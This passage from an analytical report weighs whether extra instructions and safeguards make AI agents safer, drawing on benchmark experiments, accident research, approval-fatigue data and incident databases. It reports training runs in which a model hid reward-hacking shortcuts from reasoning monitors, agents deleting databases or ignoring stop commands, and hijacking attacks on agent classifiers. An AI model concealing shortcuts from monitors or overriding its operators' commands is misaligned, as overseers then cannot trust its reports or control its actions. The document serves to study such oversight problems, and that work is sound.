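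The evidence therefore supports Osmani's claim well for lists of dozens or hundreds of rules that all apply at once. A context file is usually less demanding, because a rule about database migrations does not affect an agent that is fixing a typo. Still, Kutomanov cites AgentIF, a benchmark of instructions from real agent products, in which the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions. The engineer whom Davis and colleagues studied responded sensibly to this problem by putting into each agent's brief only the rules that govern the files it will change.

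### A long procedure against one sentence

A context file mostly describes a project. *When Agent Governance Helps* (Johnson and Naimi, 2026) tested a procedure that is closer to a company's operating manual. It is about 5,200 characters long and distilled from a governance framework that draws on 321 sources. It sets out a working cycle, a set of skills and nine areas in which an agent must not decide alone, such as legal matters, privacy and security exceptions. The researchers placed the procedure before every task and changed nothing else.

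The tasks came from CHI-Bench, a simulation of healthcare administration with 25 tasks in each of three domains. In prior authorisation, the agent works for a clinic that needs an insurer's approval for a treatment. In utilisation management, it works for the insurer reviewing the request. In care management, it deals with a patient simulated by another model. The agent has 87 tools and a handbook of 1,290 documents. It passes a task only if the final records satisfy every required check, and it also gets a partial score between 0 and 1.

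The procedure did nothing reliable for weaker models. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average partial score over 73 tasks moved from 0.330 to 0.333. The researchers tried several alternatives on 20 tasks with Qwen3.6, a 35-billion-parameter model:

| Added instructions | Average partial score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.431 | 2 of 20 |
| The full procedure | 0.393 | 1 of 20 |
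| The procedure cut to about 1,200 characters | 0.478 | 2 of 20 |
| One sentence telling the agent to re-read every write to confirm that it had persisted | 0.590 | 4 of 20 |

The single sentence doubled the number of passes, but only from two to four. A paired test gives a p-value of about 0.75, so the advantage could easily be due to chance. When the researchers repeated five borderline tasks, two changed outcome.

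The sentence addressed a failure that Johnson and Naimi had seen, in which the weaker agents changed a record and moved on without checking that the change had been saved. The long procedure came from general principles. The sentence worked better, as a supporter of tracing would expect, but it was also far shorter, which could explain the result instead. Separating the two explanations would require testing a short sentence aimed at an imagined failure, or a long procedure in which every line addresses a real one.

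Johnson and Naimi explain their results in terms of spare capacity. A model has to keep track of the procedure while doing the task, so a model that can barely do the task has no capacity left for the procedure. They infer this from the pattern of results and did not vary capacity directly, which they list as future work.

The results on more capable models fit the explanation only loosely. This table gives the tasks passed in ten of their comparisons:

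| Model | Domain | Without the procedure | With the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Prior authorisation | 6 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Utilisation management | 2 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Prior authorisation | 3 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Kimi 2.7-code | Prior authorisation | 3 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Kimi 2.7-code | Care management | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Kimi 2.6 | Prior authorisation | 6 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
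| Claude Fable 5 | Prior authorisation | 5 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Prior authorisation | 7 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Utilisation management | 5 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Care management | 6 of 24 | 2 of 24 |

The gains in prior authorisation are the best evidence for the procedure. With Gemini and with Kimi 2.7-code, five tasks went from fail to pass and none went from pass to fail. But Kimi 2.6 and Claude Fable 5 passed slightly fewer prior authorisation tasks with the procedure. It also lowered Gemini's average partial score in utilisation management by 0.25 and Kimi 2.7-code's in care management by 0.19. A team that tested the procedure in one domain and then applied it everywhere could have made its agents worse.

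The procedure's wording caused at least one failure. It required the agent to bring each case to its "correct terminal status" and never leave a determination blank. In some prior authorisation cases, a tool recommended submitting the request even though something in the file disqualified it. One model always overrode the tool in these cases, and another always deferred to it.

Adding a sentence that allowed the agent to override the tool changed nothing. When the researchers rewrote the original paragraph so that denying, holding or escalating a case also counted as finishing it, the most persistently failing task went from a score of 0 to a full pass. The researchers have not checked whether the new wording makes agents refuse requests they should submit.

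### Criteria for the particular task

Johnson and Naimi also gave Opus 4.8 a description of what complete work on each case would contain. They based it on the case's policy documents and published standards, without using the benchmark's answer key. In single attempts, the model passed 17 of 25 prior authorisation tasks, up from 10 with the general procedure. In utilisation management, passes rose from 4 of 25 to an average of about 10. In care management, the general procedure did better, with 14 passes against 10, although the two runs used different simulated patients. The paper's headline figure of 84% for prior authorisation comes from selecting among five attempts at each task, so it isn't comparable with the other results.

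They describe these criteria as replacing the general procedure. But in the configuration they tested, the agent received the procedure as well as the criteria for the case and some general advice on making decisions. The best results in two domains therefore came from agents with more instructions, and the added text was relevant to the case, so length alone is a poor guide to whether instructions will help.

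The researchers refined the criteria after seeing which of the same 25 tasks the agent had failed. Like requiring safeguards to trace to documented failures, this can produce criteria that fit only those failures. To check for this, the researchers removed the case-specific facts, kept everything else fixed, and ran the tasks again. The agent passed 12 tasks instead of 17. It failed seven tasks that it had passed with the facts and passed two that it had failed with them, too few changes to rule out chance.

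Johnson and Naimi conclude that most of the improvement comes from general advice that would apply to other cases. That is plausible, but the check used the same 25 tasks, and they agree that new tasks would be a stronger test.

### Permanent costs and rare harms

These results fit a principle from Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) that standing context should justify its permanent cost. Standing context is text that a model reads on every task, whether or not the task needs it. In Gloaguen and colleagues' study, developers' files added 15 cents to the cost of the average CtxBench task with Sonnet 4.5. At that rate, a team that ran 1,000 similar tasks a month would pay $1,800 a year for its file. The file may also reduce the model's compliance with other instructions.

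An instruction can justify that cost without raising the success rate. It might enforce a convention that no test checks, or save time, as the warning about opshin's test suite seems to have done. It might also prevent a rare disaster, although a written instruction stops only some of the failures it addresses. To take invented figures, an instruction that halved a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million would be worth $5,000 a year, more than the whole file costs. A team that looked only at task success and cost would see an extra $1,800 and no benefit, and might delete the instruction.

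None of these experiments could have detected such a benefit. Gloaguen and colleagues ran 1,752 attempts without a context file. If an agent does something disastrous in one task out of 10,000, there is an 84% chance that it would not have done so in any of those attempts. Even if it had, the tests would have caught the disaster only if it also broke the code. Gloaguen and colleagues note that they did not measure security, and they cite earlier work in which asking models for secure code made the code significantly more secure. Jarmak holds that engineers can add controls before they have evidence of how common a failure is.

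The experiments also do not test the tracing requirement, because none of them compared a file whose every line traces to a past failure with one full of precautions. The nearest comparison is between developers' files and model-written ones. The developers' files did better, which might reflect lessons from experience, but it might equally be because they tended to be shorter and repeated less of the existing documentation.

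All of these studies tested written instructions, which an agent can ignore. Johnson and Naimi's experiment with the general procedure fully covered only eight of the 26 components in their framework and left out human approval and enforced policies. Jarmak discusses an incident in which an agent could reach both a database and its backups, and points out that a warning in the prompt does not remove any of an agent's capabilities. To keep the agents from doing damage, Khatri used test machines that could not reach GitHub, held no GitHub credentials and blocked the command for publishing code. Those limits applied in every condition, so the experiment cannot show what they prevented or whether they slowed the agents down.

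## How can adding a safeguard create new risk?

In the experiments on instructions, extra rules often added expense and took up attention without improving the work. Accident researchers make a stronger claim, that a safeguard can cause an accident or weaken the safeguards around it. They developed this argument by studying reactors, hospitals and building sites, long before AI models ran commands on servers.

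### The argument from accident research

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to have serious accidents, however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators often cannot see. An article from the Rotman School of Management cites the example of a nuclear power plant, where nobody can walk into the core to see what is happening. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning they have little slack, so a fault can spread before anyone works out what it is.

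A safety device adds another part to such a system. Perrow's cases include Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit. Its builders added a metal plate late in the project as a safety measure. In 1966 the plate came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

This doesn't count against safeguards that add slack. The PocketOS deletion was over before anybody could react, and Railway's delay loosens the coupling by giving people time to react. A monitor that automatically shut down servers whenever it detected something odd would tighten the coupling.

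After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US officials rushed to post more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that redundancy, the use of spare parts or people in case one fails, could make the sites less secure. Each extra guard might be working with the attackers. Guards may also shirk because each assumes that somebody else is watching. And the people running a site may take bigger risks when they feel well protected, which Sagan called overcompensation.

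Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody had public data on how strong these effects are. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, one guard is 75% effective, and each guard who joins takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of all of them. Bunn compared this with versions in which each newcomer leaves the others with 85% or 95% of their previous effectiveness. If attackers have to get past every guard, the chance of stopping them works out as follows, in per cent:

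| Guards | Each newcomer costs 15 points | Each newcomer leaves 85% | Each newcomer leaves 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 2 | 84 | 87 | 92 |
| 3 | 83 | 90 | 97 |
| 4 | 76 | 92 | 98 |
| 5 | 56 | 92 | 99 |
| 6 | 0 | 91 | 99 |

Under Sagan's assumption, two guards are best and six are useless, but under the mildest assumption the sixth guard does no harm. Bunn added that having more guards could make each one more effective. A few guards who expect to lose may run away, and a larger force can require two people to always be present for critical jobs, which makes it harder for one traitor to do damage. He proposed settling the question with data from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already run.

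*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a generic security system. Errors that affected several guards at once made the system backfire, and shirking made this worse, but overcompensation did not make it backfire. The simulation supports part of Sagan's reasoning, though it cannot show how often real systems behave this way.

Richard Cook, a physician who wrote about patient safety, argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that a catastrophe needs several small faults to coincide, and that the mix of faults in a system keeps changing. Exactly the same accident is therefore very unlikely to happen again. A fix added afterward to block the accident's last step prevents little, and it usually makes the system more complex and more tightly coupled.

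If Cook is right, requiring every safeguard to trace to a documented failure tends to favor the least useful safeguards, those that fit the previous accident. But his treatise is a short list of principles without data, and it applies to some agent failures better than others. Many copies of the same model do similar work every day, so a coding agent's mistakes recur, which is why Hashimoto's context file was worth writing. The PocketOS deletion is closer to what Cook describes, because several faults had to coincide, but Railway's remedy would also stop accidents that begin differently.

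Safety measures can also do harm just by piling up. *Safety clutter and what to do about it* (Provan, 2020) uses the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities performed in the name of safety that may not make work safer. Provan developed the idea with Drew Rae and other researchers, who attribute clutter to duplicated activities, rules extended to situations they don't suit, and excessive detail. Clutter takes time away from useful precautions. It also makes people cynical, so they complete the paperwork without changing how they work.

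A researcher at Griffith University told myosh, a safety software company, that none of the organisations in the team's study demanded evidence before adding a safety activity, and that adding one was easier than removing one. This supports the tracing requirement, under which anyone adding a safeguard must first show evidence. The evidence that safety clutter causes deaths is weaker. *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), a news item from the Australian safety institute AIHS, reports that serious injuries and deaths in North American construction have stopped falling despite decades of investment. The researchers attribute a significant part of this plateau to clutter, but it could have many other causes.

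### A simple model

A short formula can combine several of these ideas. Suppose that without safeguards a dangerous failure would occur in a given year with probability *h*. Each safeguard misses it with probability *p*. A fraction *b* of those misses comes from a cause that defeats all the safeguards at once, such as a stolen administrator password. This is common-cause failure. Each safeguard also has a probability *q* of causing a failure itself. With *n* safeguards, where *n* is at least one, the yearly risk is about:

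*h*[*bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)ⁿ] + *nq*

Inside the square brackets, *bp* is the chance that a shared cause defeats everything, and the other term is the chance that every safeguard misses for its own reasons. The final term, *nq*, is the risk that the safeguards add. Here is the result with invented values of *h* = 0.1, *p* = 0.1, *b* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.0005:

| Safeguards | Original failure gets through | Safeguards cause a failure | Total risk |
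|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 1.05% |
| 2 | 0.18% | 0.10% | 0.28% |
| 3 | 0.11% | 0.15% | 0.26% |
| 4 | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.30% |

The first safeguard cuts the total risk from 10% to about 1%. The third barely lowers it, and the fourth raises it. With 19 safeguards, the total is back to 1.05%, the same as with one.

Another safeguard is worth adding as long as it reduces the first column by more than *q*. If *q* doubles, the best number of safeguards falls from three to two, and if *q* is ten times smaller, it rises to four. It also rises to four if each safeguard misses 30% of failures instead of 10%, because weaker safeguards leave more failures for another one to catch. For a rarer failure, with *h* at 0.01, the best number is two.

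Because of shared causes, no number of safeguards can lower the risk below *hbp*, or 0.1% in this example. A team with two safeguards would cut its risk from 0.28% to 0.20% by removing the shared cause, but only to 0.26% by adding a third safeguard.

Among other simplifications, the formula treats a failure that a safeguard causes as being as bad as the one it prevents, although a false alarm that delays a software release is much less serious than a lost database. It also keeps *p* and *q* fixed as safeguards accumulate. If people take less care as safeguards are added, *p* rises with *n*. If safeguards interfere with each other in pairs, the added risk grows faster than *nq*, because four safeguards form six pairs and the 14 stacked mechanisms in the Purdue project form 91.

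Still, under this model, the tracing requirement has a gap. A documented failure is evidence about *h* and about what the existing safeguards missed, but not about *q* or whether the new safeguard would share their weaknesses.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve commands and changes to files. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They may look harder at occasional requests than at frequent ones. But plans may also give them more to object to, and a high approval rate for commands could be harmless because most commands are safe.

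Anthropic tested this by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The miss rate *p* therefore rose from about 83% to about 95%, so adding approval requests may make a team's existing ones less effective.

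Careful users may do better than these testers did, because the testers had no code of their own at stake and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the requests. In auto mode, the replacement, a second model judges each action and blocks the risky ones. It stopped 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

Users also switched off the old safeguard. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and Anthropic considers many of those rules broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. An auditor who knew only that the company had an approval step would have overestimated the protection it provided.

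False alarms are a problem for automatic checks too. The version of auto mode in Anthropic's engineering post has two stages. The first, which is quick and strict, blocked 8.5% of 10,000 actions from ordinary work and missed 6.6% of a small set of 52 dangerous ones. A slower second stage reviews whatever the first flags and can let it through. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The second stage makes the system more usable but less strict, because an action is blocked only if both stages flag it. In the model above, by contrast, any safeguard can stop the failure by itself.

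Anthropic's experiment had one reviewer per request, so it did not test whether reviewers shirk when they share the job. Amazon is well placed to test this because it requires two people to review each change to a critical system. The company could plant faulty changes, as nuclear sites stage mock attacks, and compare how often one reviewer and two reviewers catch them.

Users could also overcompensate, since Anthropic promotes auto mode partly as a way to leave agents running for hours, and more unattended work means more chances for something to go wrong. But their behaviour would have to change a lot to cancel the benefit. On the experiment's figures, an agent could attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands under auto mode before the same number got through.

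### Attackers use a security scanner

Many companies automatically run Trivy, an open-source scanner, to check for known vulnerabilities when they build software. On 19 March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of it, according to the vulnerability record from GCVE (2026). They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's automation service, so companies requesting an older version received malware too. The automated scans then ran code that stole access keys, cloud tokens and cryptocurrency wallets, as Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack via Trivy and LiteLLM* explains.

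The campaign spread from the Trivy scanner to other open-source projects, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026). Software Improvement Group's *LiteLLM supply chain attack explained* (2026) describes how the attackers used Trivy to plant a backdoor in LiteLLM, a widely installed gateway to AI models. Codekeeper's *Trivy Compromise, Not LiteLLM, Drove Most of the March Supply Chain Exposure* cites a count by the security firm SOCRadar that identified 2,188 affected organisations. The attackers had taken data from 95% of them before the malicious LiteLLM releases appeared, although early reports blamed LiteLLM for most of the damage.

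A scanner is an attractive target because it runs unattended in many companies, where it can reach their secrets. While the malware was live, a company that scanned its code after every change gave the attackers more opportunities than one that scanned once a month. The same risk applies to a monitor that reads everything an AI agent does, or that holds credentials so that it can step in.

Companies can keep scanning and make it safer without adding another layer of scanning. They can reduce *q* by limiting what the scanner can reach. They can also specify the exact code they want by its cryptographic fingerprint, which an attacker cannot redirect as easily as a version label.

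Trivy's maintainers had also responded to a documented failure. After an earlier breach in late February, they replaced their credentials but did not revoke all the old ones at once, which may have let the attackers back in. Linking the replacement to the first breach would have satisfied the tracing requirement without showing that the work was incomplete.

### A penalty makes shortcuts harder to see

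Google described a case in which one safeguard weakened another. Developers train models partly by scoring their work, and a model can learn shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task, such as exploiting a flaw in the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking. One safeguard is to penalise shortcuts during training. Another is to read the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, where it often mentions these shortcuts.

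*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms, fell by 61% during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

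If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while those visible in the reasoning fell by about a tenth. Someone who relied on the reasoning would have seen a small improvement even though the total number of shortcuts rose.

The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable Google run, where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, and the company cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

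Keeping the penalty away from the reasoning may not be enough. In small experiments described in *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised a model for admitting in its final answer that it had cheated, and the admission disappeared from its reasoning as well. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* lists safety training and monitoring reasoning among complementary layers of defence. Google's run suggests that such layers can interact in the way Perrow feared, even when each makes sense on its own.

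### When do layers help?

High-reliability theory is more hopeful than Perrow's view. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and similar operations, which do dangerous, tightly coupled work with few serious accidents. They credited overlapping checks, constant training and a culture in which anyone of any rank can stop the work when they spot a problem. Cook also thinks layered defences usually succeed, since they stop most faults before they become accidents.

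Those organisations rehearse the same operations for years with fairly stable equipment. A company that uses AI agents may replace the underlying model every few months, which gives its staff less time to learn how the system fails. So although the research is good evidence that layers can work under demanding conditions, it is weaker evidence that they will work for agents.

The engineering case for redundancy, as Institutional Investor quotes Sagan, is that "even unreliable components, if independent" and arranged in parallel, can quickly make a system more reliable. For example, three fully independent safeguards that each miss 10% of failures would together miss one in 1,000.

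The International AI Safety Report, an expert review with contributors from many countries, applies this reasoning to AI and calls it defence in depth. In *Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe four layers: training, protections in the product such as filters, monitoring after release, and society's ability to withstand harm. They acknowledge that every current technique has flaws, but argue that combining them gives much stronger protection. The simple model supports this claim, because additional layers are worth more when each one is unreliable.

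Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 7% chance of success. A safeguard can therefore look strong against a single accident and still fail against someone who keeps trying. Attackers, unlike accidents, can also search for a weakness that several layers share.

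Designers can make shared weaknesses less likely. In auto mode, one check looks for hidden instructions in the web pages and files that the agent reads. The classifier that approves actions receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands, so neither text that hijacks the agent nor the agent's own explanations can directly influence it.

The protection added by auto mode's extra layers is hard to measure. In a test by the firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's latest models succeeded in auto mode. But attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it, so the extra layers had almost nothing left to catch.

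A trial with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, was more informative. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the successful ones to improve the classifier, an existing safeguard. On new attacks, the improved version caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. As Cook warned, the change brought new failures, but it was still worthwhile because the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

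A team deciding whether to add another layer needs to know how well that layer catches the failures the existing ones miss. In Anthropic's experiment with the 1,053 testers, the classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers rejected only six of those. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have rejected about 16, so the commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too. Adding the testers' approval to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A team that knew only that the testers caught 13.6% by themselves would have expected more than 20 times that gain.

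Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is consistent with the experiment, which tested people on one dangerous request among many routine ones. A person who sees only a few requests, each with serious consequences, has more reason to read them.

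## What can records of past AI failures show, and what do they miss?

Anthropic could measure what its classifier missed because it planted the dangerous commands itself. Most teams that want to trace a safeguard to a documented failure rely on records that others keep, and those records differ in which events they include.

### Who keeps the records

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, whose editors decide whether it describes a new incident. As Atherton and McGregor explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), editors look for a specific event, a public source, and a harm or near harm that would probably not have happened in the same way without the AI system. They don't rule on whether every allegation is true. The public learns of a company's internal failures only if the company, a customer or a journalist discloses them.

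An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot qualifies, but a robot detecting its own fault and shutting down usually doesn't. By the same rule, the database would normally have no entry for an agent's deletion command that was blocked by a permission check. The database can therefore help a team decide which safeguards to add, but it offers little evidence of whether an existing safeguard is working, which the team would need before removing it.

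Editors also usually exclude errors that stay inside a test, but they make exceptions when a test affects outsiders. For example, according to Incident 1828 in the AI Incident Database, agents in a safety test by Trajectory Labs attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch did not name the models because it had not verified which ones were involved, so a designer can't tell from its report whether their own product uses one of them.

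The OECD's monitor relies on news coverage, so it misses failures that no journalist covers. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort news events into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories, and the OECD does not independently verify the articles. A model writes each summary when the event enters the monitor, which may be why the PocketOS entry is out of date. In early December 2026, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. One of the hazards was Elon Musk's warning that AI could cause human extinction. The warning may be right, but it does not describe a failure that a safeguard could trace to.

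Companies know about failures that never reach the press. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of agent misbehaviour, its first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It was also introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By mid-October, it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. It rated two of the latest four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI decides what to publish, so outsiders cannot tell how many cases it has left out. Companies can also overlook their own incidents, as Anthropic did when it first reviewed security tests in which Claude got into outside organisations'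 systems.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, companies that supply AI for uses such as hiring will also have to report serious incidents to national regulators, usually within 15 days. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Regulators must protect trade secrets, and the Act does not require anyone to publish the reports.

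California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control over a model, or unauthorised access to its weights, that causes death or injury. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office must publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

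The PocketOS deletion would not qualify in California, because nobody was hurt and the loss was far below $1 billion. But SB 53 also requires a report if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. This clause excludes tests designed to elicit such deception.

### What the counts measure

None of these records measures how often agents fail. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) put 11 of them in a group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Some of those 11 involve criminals using AI tools. Another involves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that reportedly tried to delete the emails of Meta's AI alignment director and continued despite her commands to stop.

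At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, more than the whole group for agents and cybersecurity. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated videos around an election there and searched the local press for earlier cases. The group for agents would presumably be larger if he had spent that time looking for deleted databases. He warns readers not to treat clusters like the one for Kosovo as a measure of how often harm occurs.

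Atherton and McGregor expect the database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to under-represent harms inside private organisations. That last gap matters especially for agents, because so much of their work takes place inside companies. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* finds that press attention changes over time, with some of its 14 themes gaining coverage, some losing it and others coming and going. Fewer entries about a type of failure could therefore mean either that safeguards are working or that the press has lost interest.

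Calculating a failure rate also requires the total number of tasks. OpenAI's 19 cases might represent a very low rate if its agents completed hundreds of millions of tasks. A company that published no cases could have a much higher rate, and ranking the two companies by published incidents would favor the one that disclosed less.

### From incidents to design advice

Teams looking for past failures relevant to their own system get poor results when they search by product name, because a popular model accumulates incidents from unrelated uses, and the most relevant failure may involve a different model. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes a method developed by Trustible, a company that sells AI governance software. A language model writes a short statement of what each failed system was for, as someone might have written it before the failure.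 Software then compares these statements with the purpose of the team's system. A team building a coding assistant would find an incident in which another company's assistant produced unlicensed code.

This method might not have helped PocketOS. Its agent was doing ordinary coding work, and the danger came from a token it could access, which a statement of the agent's purpose would probably not have mentioned. Kornilova and colleagues also warn against treating the absence of a matching incident as evidence that there is no risk.

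Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, use incident records to find out which kinds of safeguard are missing. They screened 363 candidate cases and kept 62 failures of agents that planned and used tools. Of these, 35 came from the AI Incident Database and nearly all the rest from companies' or researchers' own accounts. They excluded robots, benchmark studies and cases without enough detail about what went wrong. An AI model extracted the features of each case, and fixed rules then assigned it to one main layer of governance and any others that contributed:

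| Layer of governance | Main layer | Main or contributing layer |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on a single agent, such as narrow permissions | 52 | 53 |
| Controls on how agents affect each other | 7 | 17 |
| Human oversight | 2 | 43 |
| Operations, such as monitoring and rollback | 1 | 49 |

The paper's main finding is that 82% of the failures (51 of 62) involved more than one layer. Elsewhere, it reports that 83% of incidents had causes that single-agent controls do not reach. That looks like a mistake, because 83% is the share of the 52 single-agent failures that also involved operations. By the paper's counts, at least 53 of the 62 incidents (85%) involved a layer other than the single agent. The paper also gives both 68% and 69% for the share of single-agent failures that involved human oversight, and the correct figure is 69% (36 of 52). These discrepancies are too small to affect the argument.

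The rule for coding the main layer matters much more. When several layers contributed to a failure, Telukunta and colleagues assign it to the earliest one that would have stopped it if it had worked correctly, starting with controls on the single agent. Together, these controls could stop almost any failure, because they include narrow permissions and a circuit breaker that halts a misbehaving agent. At PocketOS, a narrower token would have prevented the deletion, so the incident would count mainly as a single-agent failure, even though Railway's missing delay was an operations problem. If they had chosen the last contributing layer instead, operations would have been the main layer in 49 of the 62 incidents rather than one.

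Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge that their rule pushes incidents towards the first layer. They predicted that a material share of failures would belong mainly to human oversight or interactions between agents, but report that the data did not support this. They base their case on the contributing layers instead.

The contributing layers are the least reliable part of the coding. When a second AI model from another company applied the same instructions, the two models agreed fairly well on which cases to include and on the main layer, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But on average they shared only 17% of the contributing layers that either one listed. They could still have agreed that an incident involved several layers while disagreeing about which ones, so the 82% finding may be more reliable than any claim about a particular layer.

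The study also has no comparison group of agents that did not fail. If most companies have weak oversight, weak oversight will appear in most failures whether or not it causes them. Telukunta and colleagues separately scored 35 companies' public descriptions of their agents, and 28 had the same profile, with a few controls in three of the layers and none on interactions between agents.

Their main advice is to start monitoring how agents affect each other, for example by mapping which agents share data. They point out that 17 incidents involved this layer, while only three of the 22 tools they examined covered it even partially. This makes sense for a company with hundreds of interacting agents, but the incident data support it only modestly, because ten of the 17 cases depend on the unreliable contributing codes.

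Hindsight is a problem for any study of past failures. Once people know how a failure ended, they can nearly always name a control that would have stopped it, but beforehand that control may have been one of hundreds of plausible precautions. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to track what people knew at each stage. A team could do the same by recording the cause it suspected on the day of the failure separately from the cause it identified later.

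### Failures with no history

Records of past failures cannot show the risks of something that agents have only just become able to do. In the CASE sample, failures that mainly concern interactions between agents appear only from 2024, as companies began to run several agents together. A designer who consulted the same records in 2023 would have found no such failure to justify a safeguard.

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) describes a monitoring system designed around documented agent failures. It looks for changes in an agent's behaviour, unequal treatment of different groups, and harmless-looking steps that add up to something harmful, such as a series of bank transfers just below a reporting limit. Marín and Chaudhary concede that some failures may not fit these categories, including certain forms of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only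 until it can safely pursue a different goal. Their framework allows for new categories as people document new failures, which works if the first deceptive model does little damage.

A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If an agent has a probability *p* of failing on each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

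After 10,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. A company that then ran the agent a million times a year could still have up to 300 failures a year on average. To lower that limit to one failure a year, the company would need three million clean runs. Testing would cost about $3.5 million at $1.15 a run, which is the cost of a coding task with Sonnet 4.5 and no context file in Gloaguen and colleagues' study. The true failure rate might be far below the upper bound, or even zero, but the company could not establish that from the clean runs alone.

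The rule also holds only if future work resembles the test runs and somebody would notice a failure. Running 100 tasks 100 times each covers far fewer situations than running 10,000 different tasks, and the count has to start again when the company replaces the model. Telukunta and colleagues apply the rule to the 35 companies' agents. None had a documented control on interactions between agents, so they calculate that at most 8.6% of similar deployments have one. But they treated a control as absent whenever they found no public evidence of it. The 8.6% is therefore an upper limit on how many publicly describe such controls, and much weaker evidence of how many have them.

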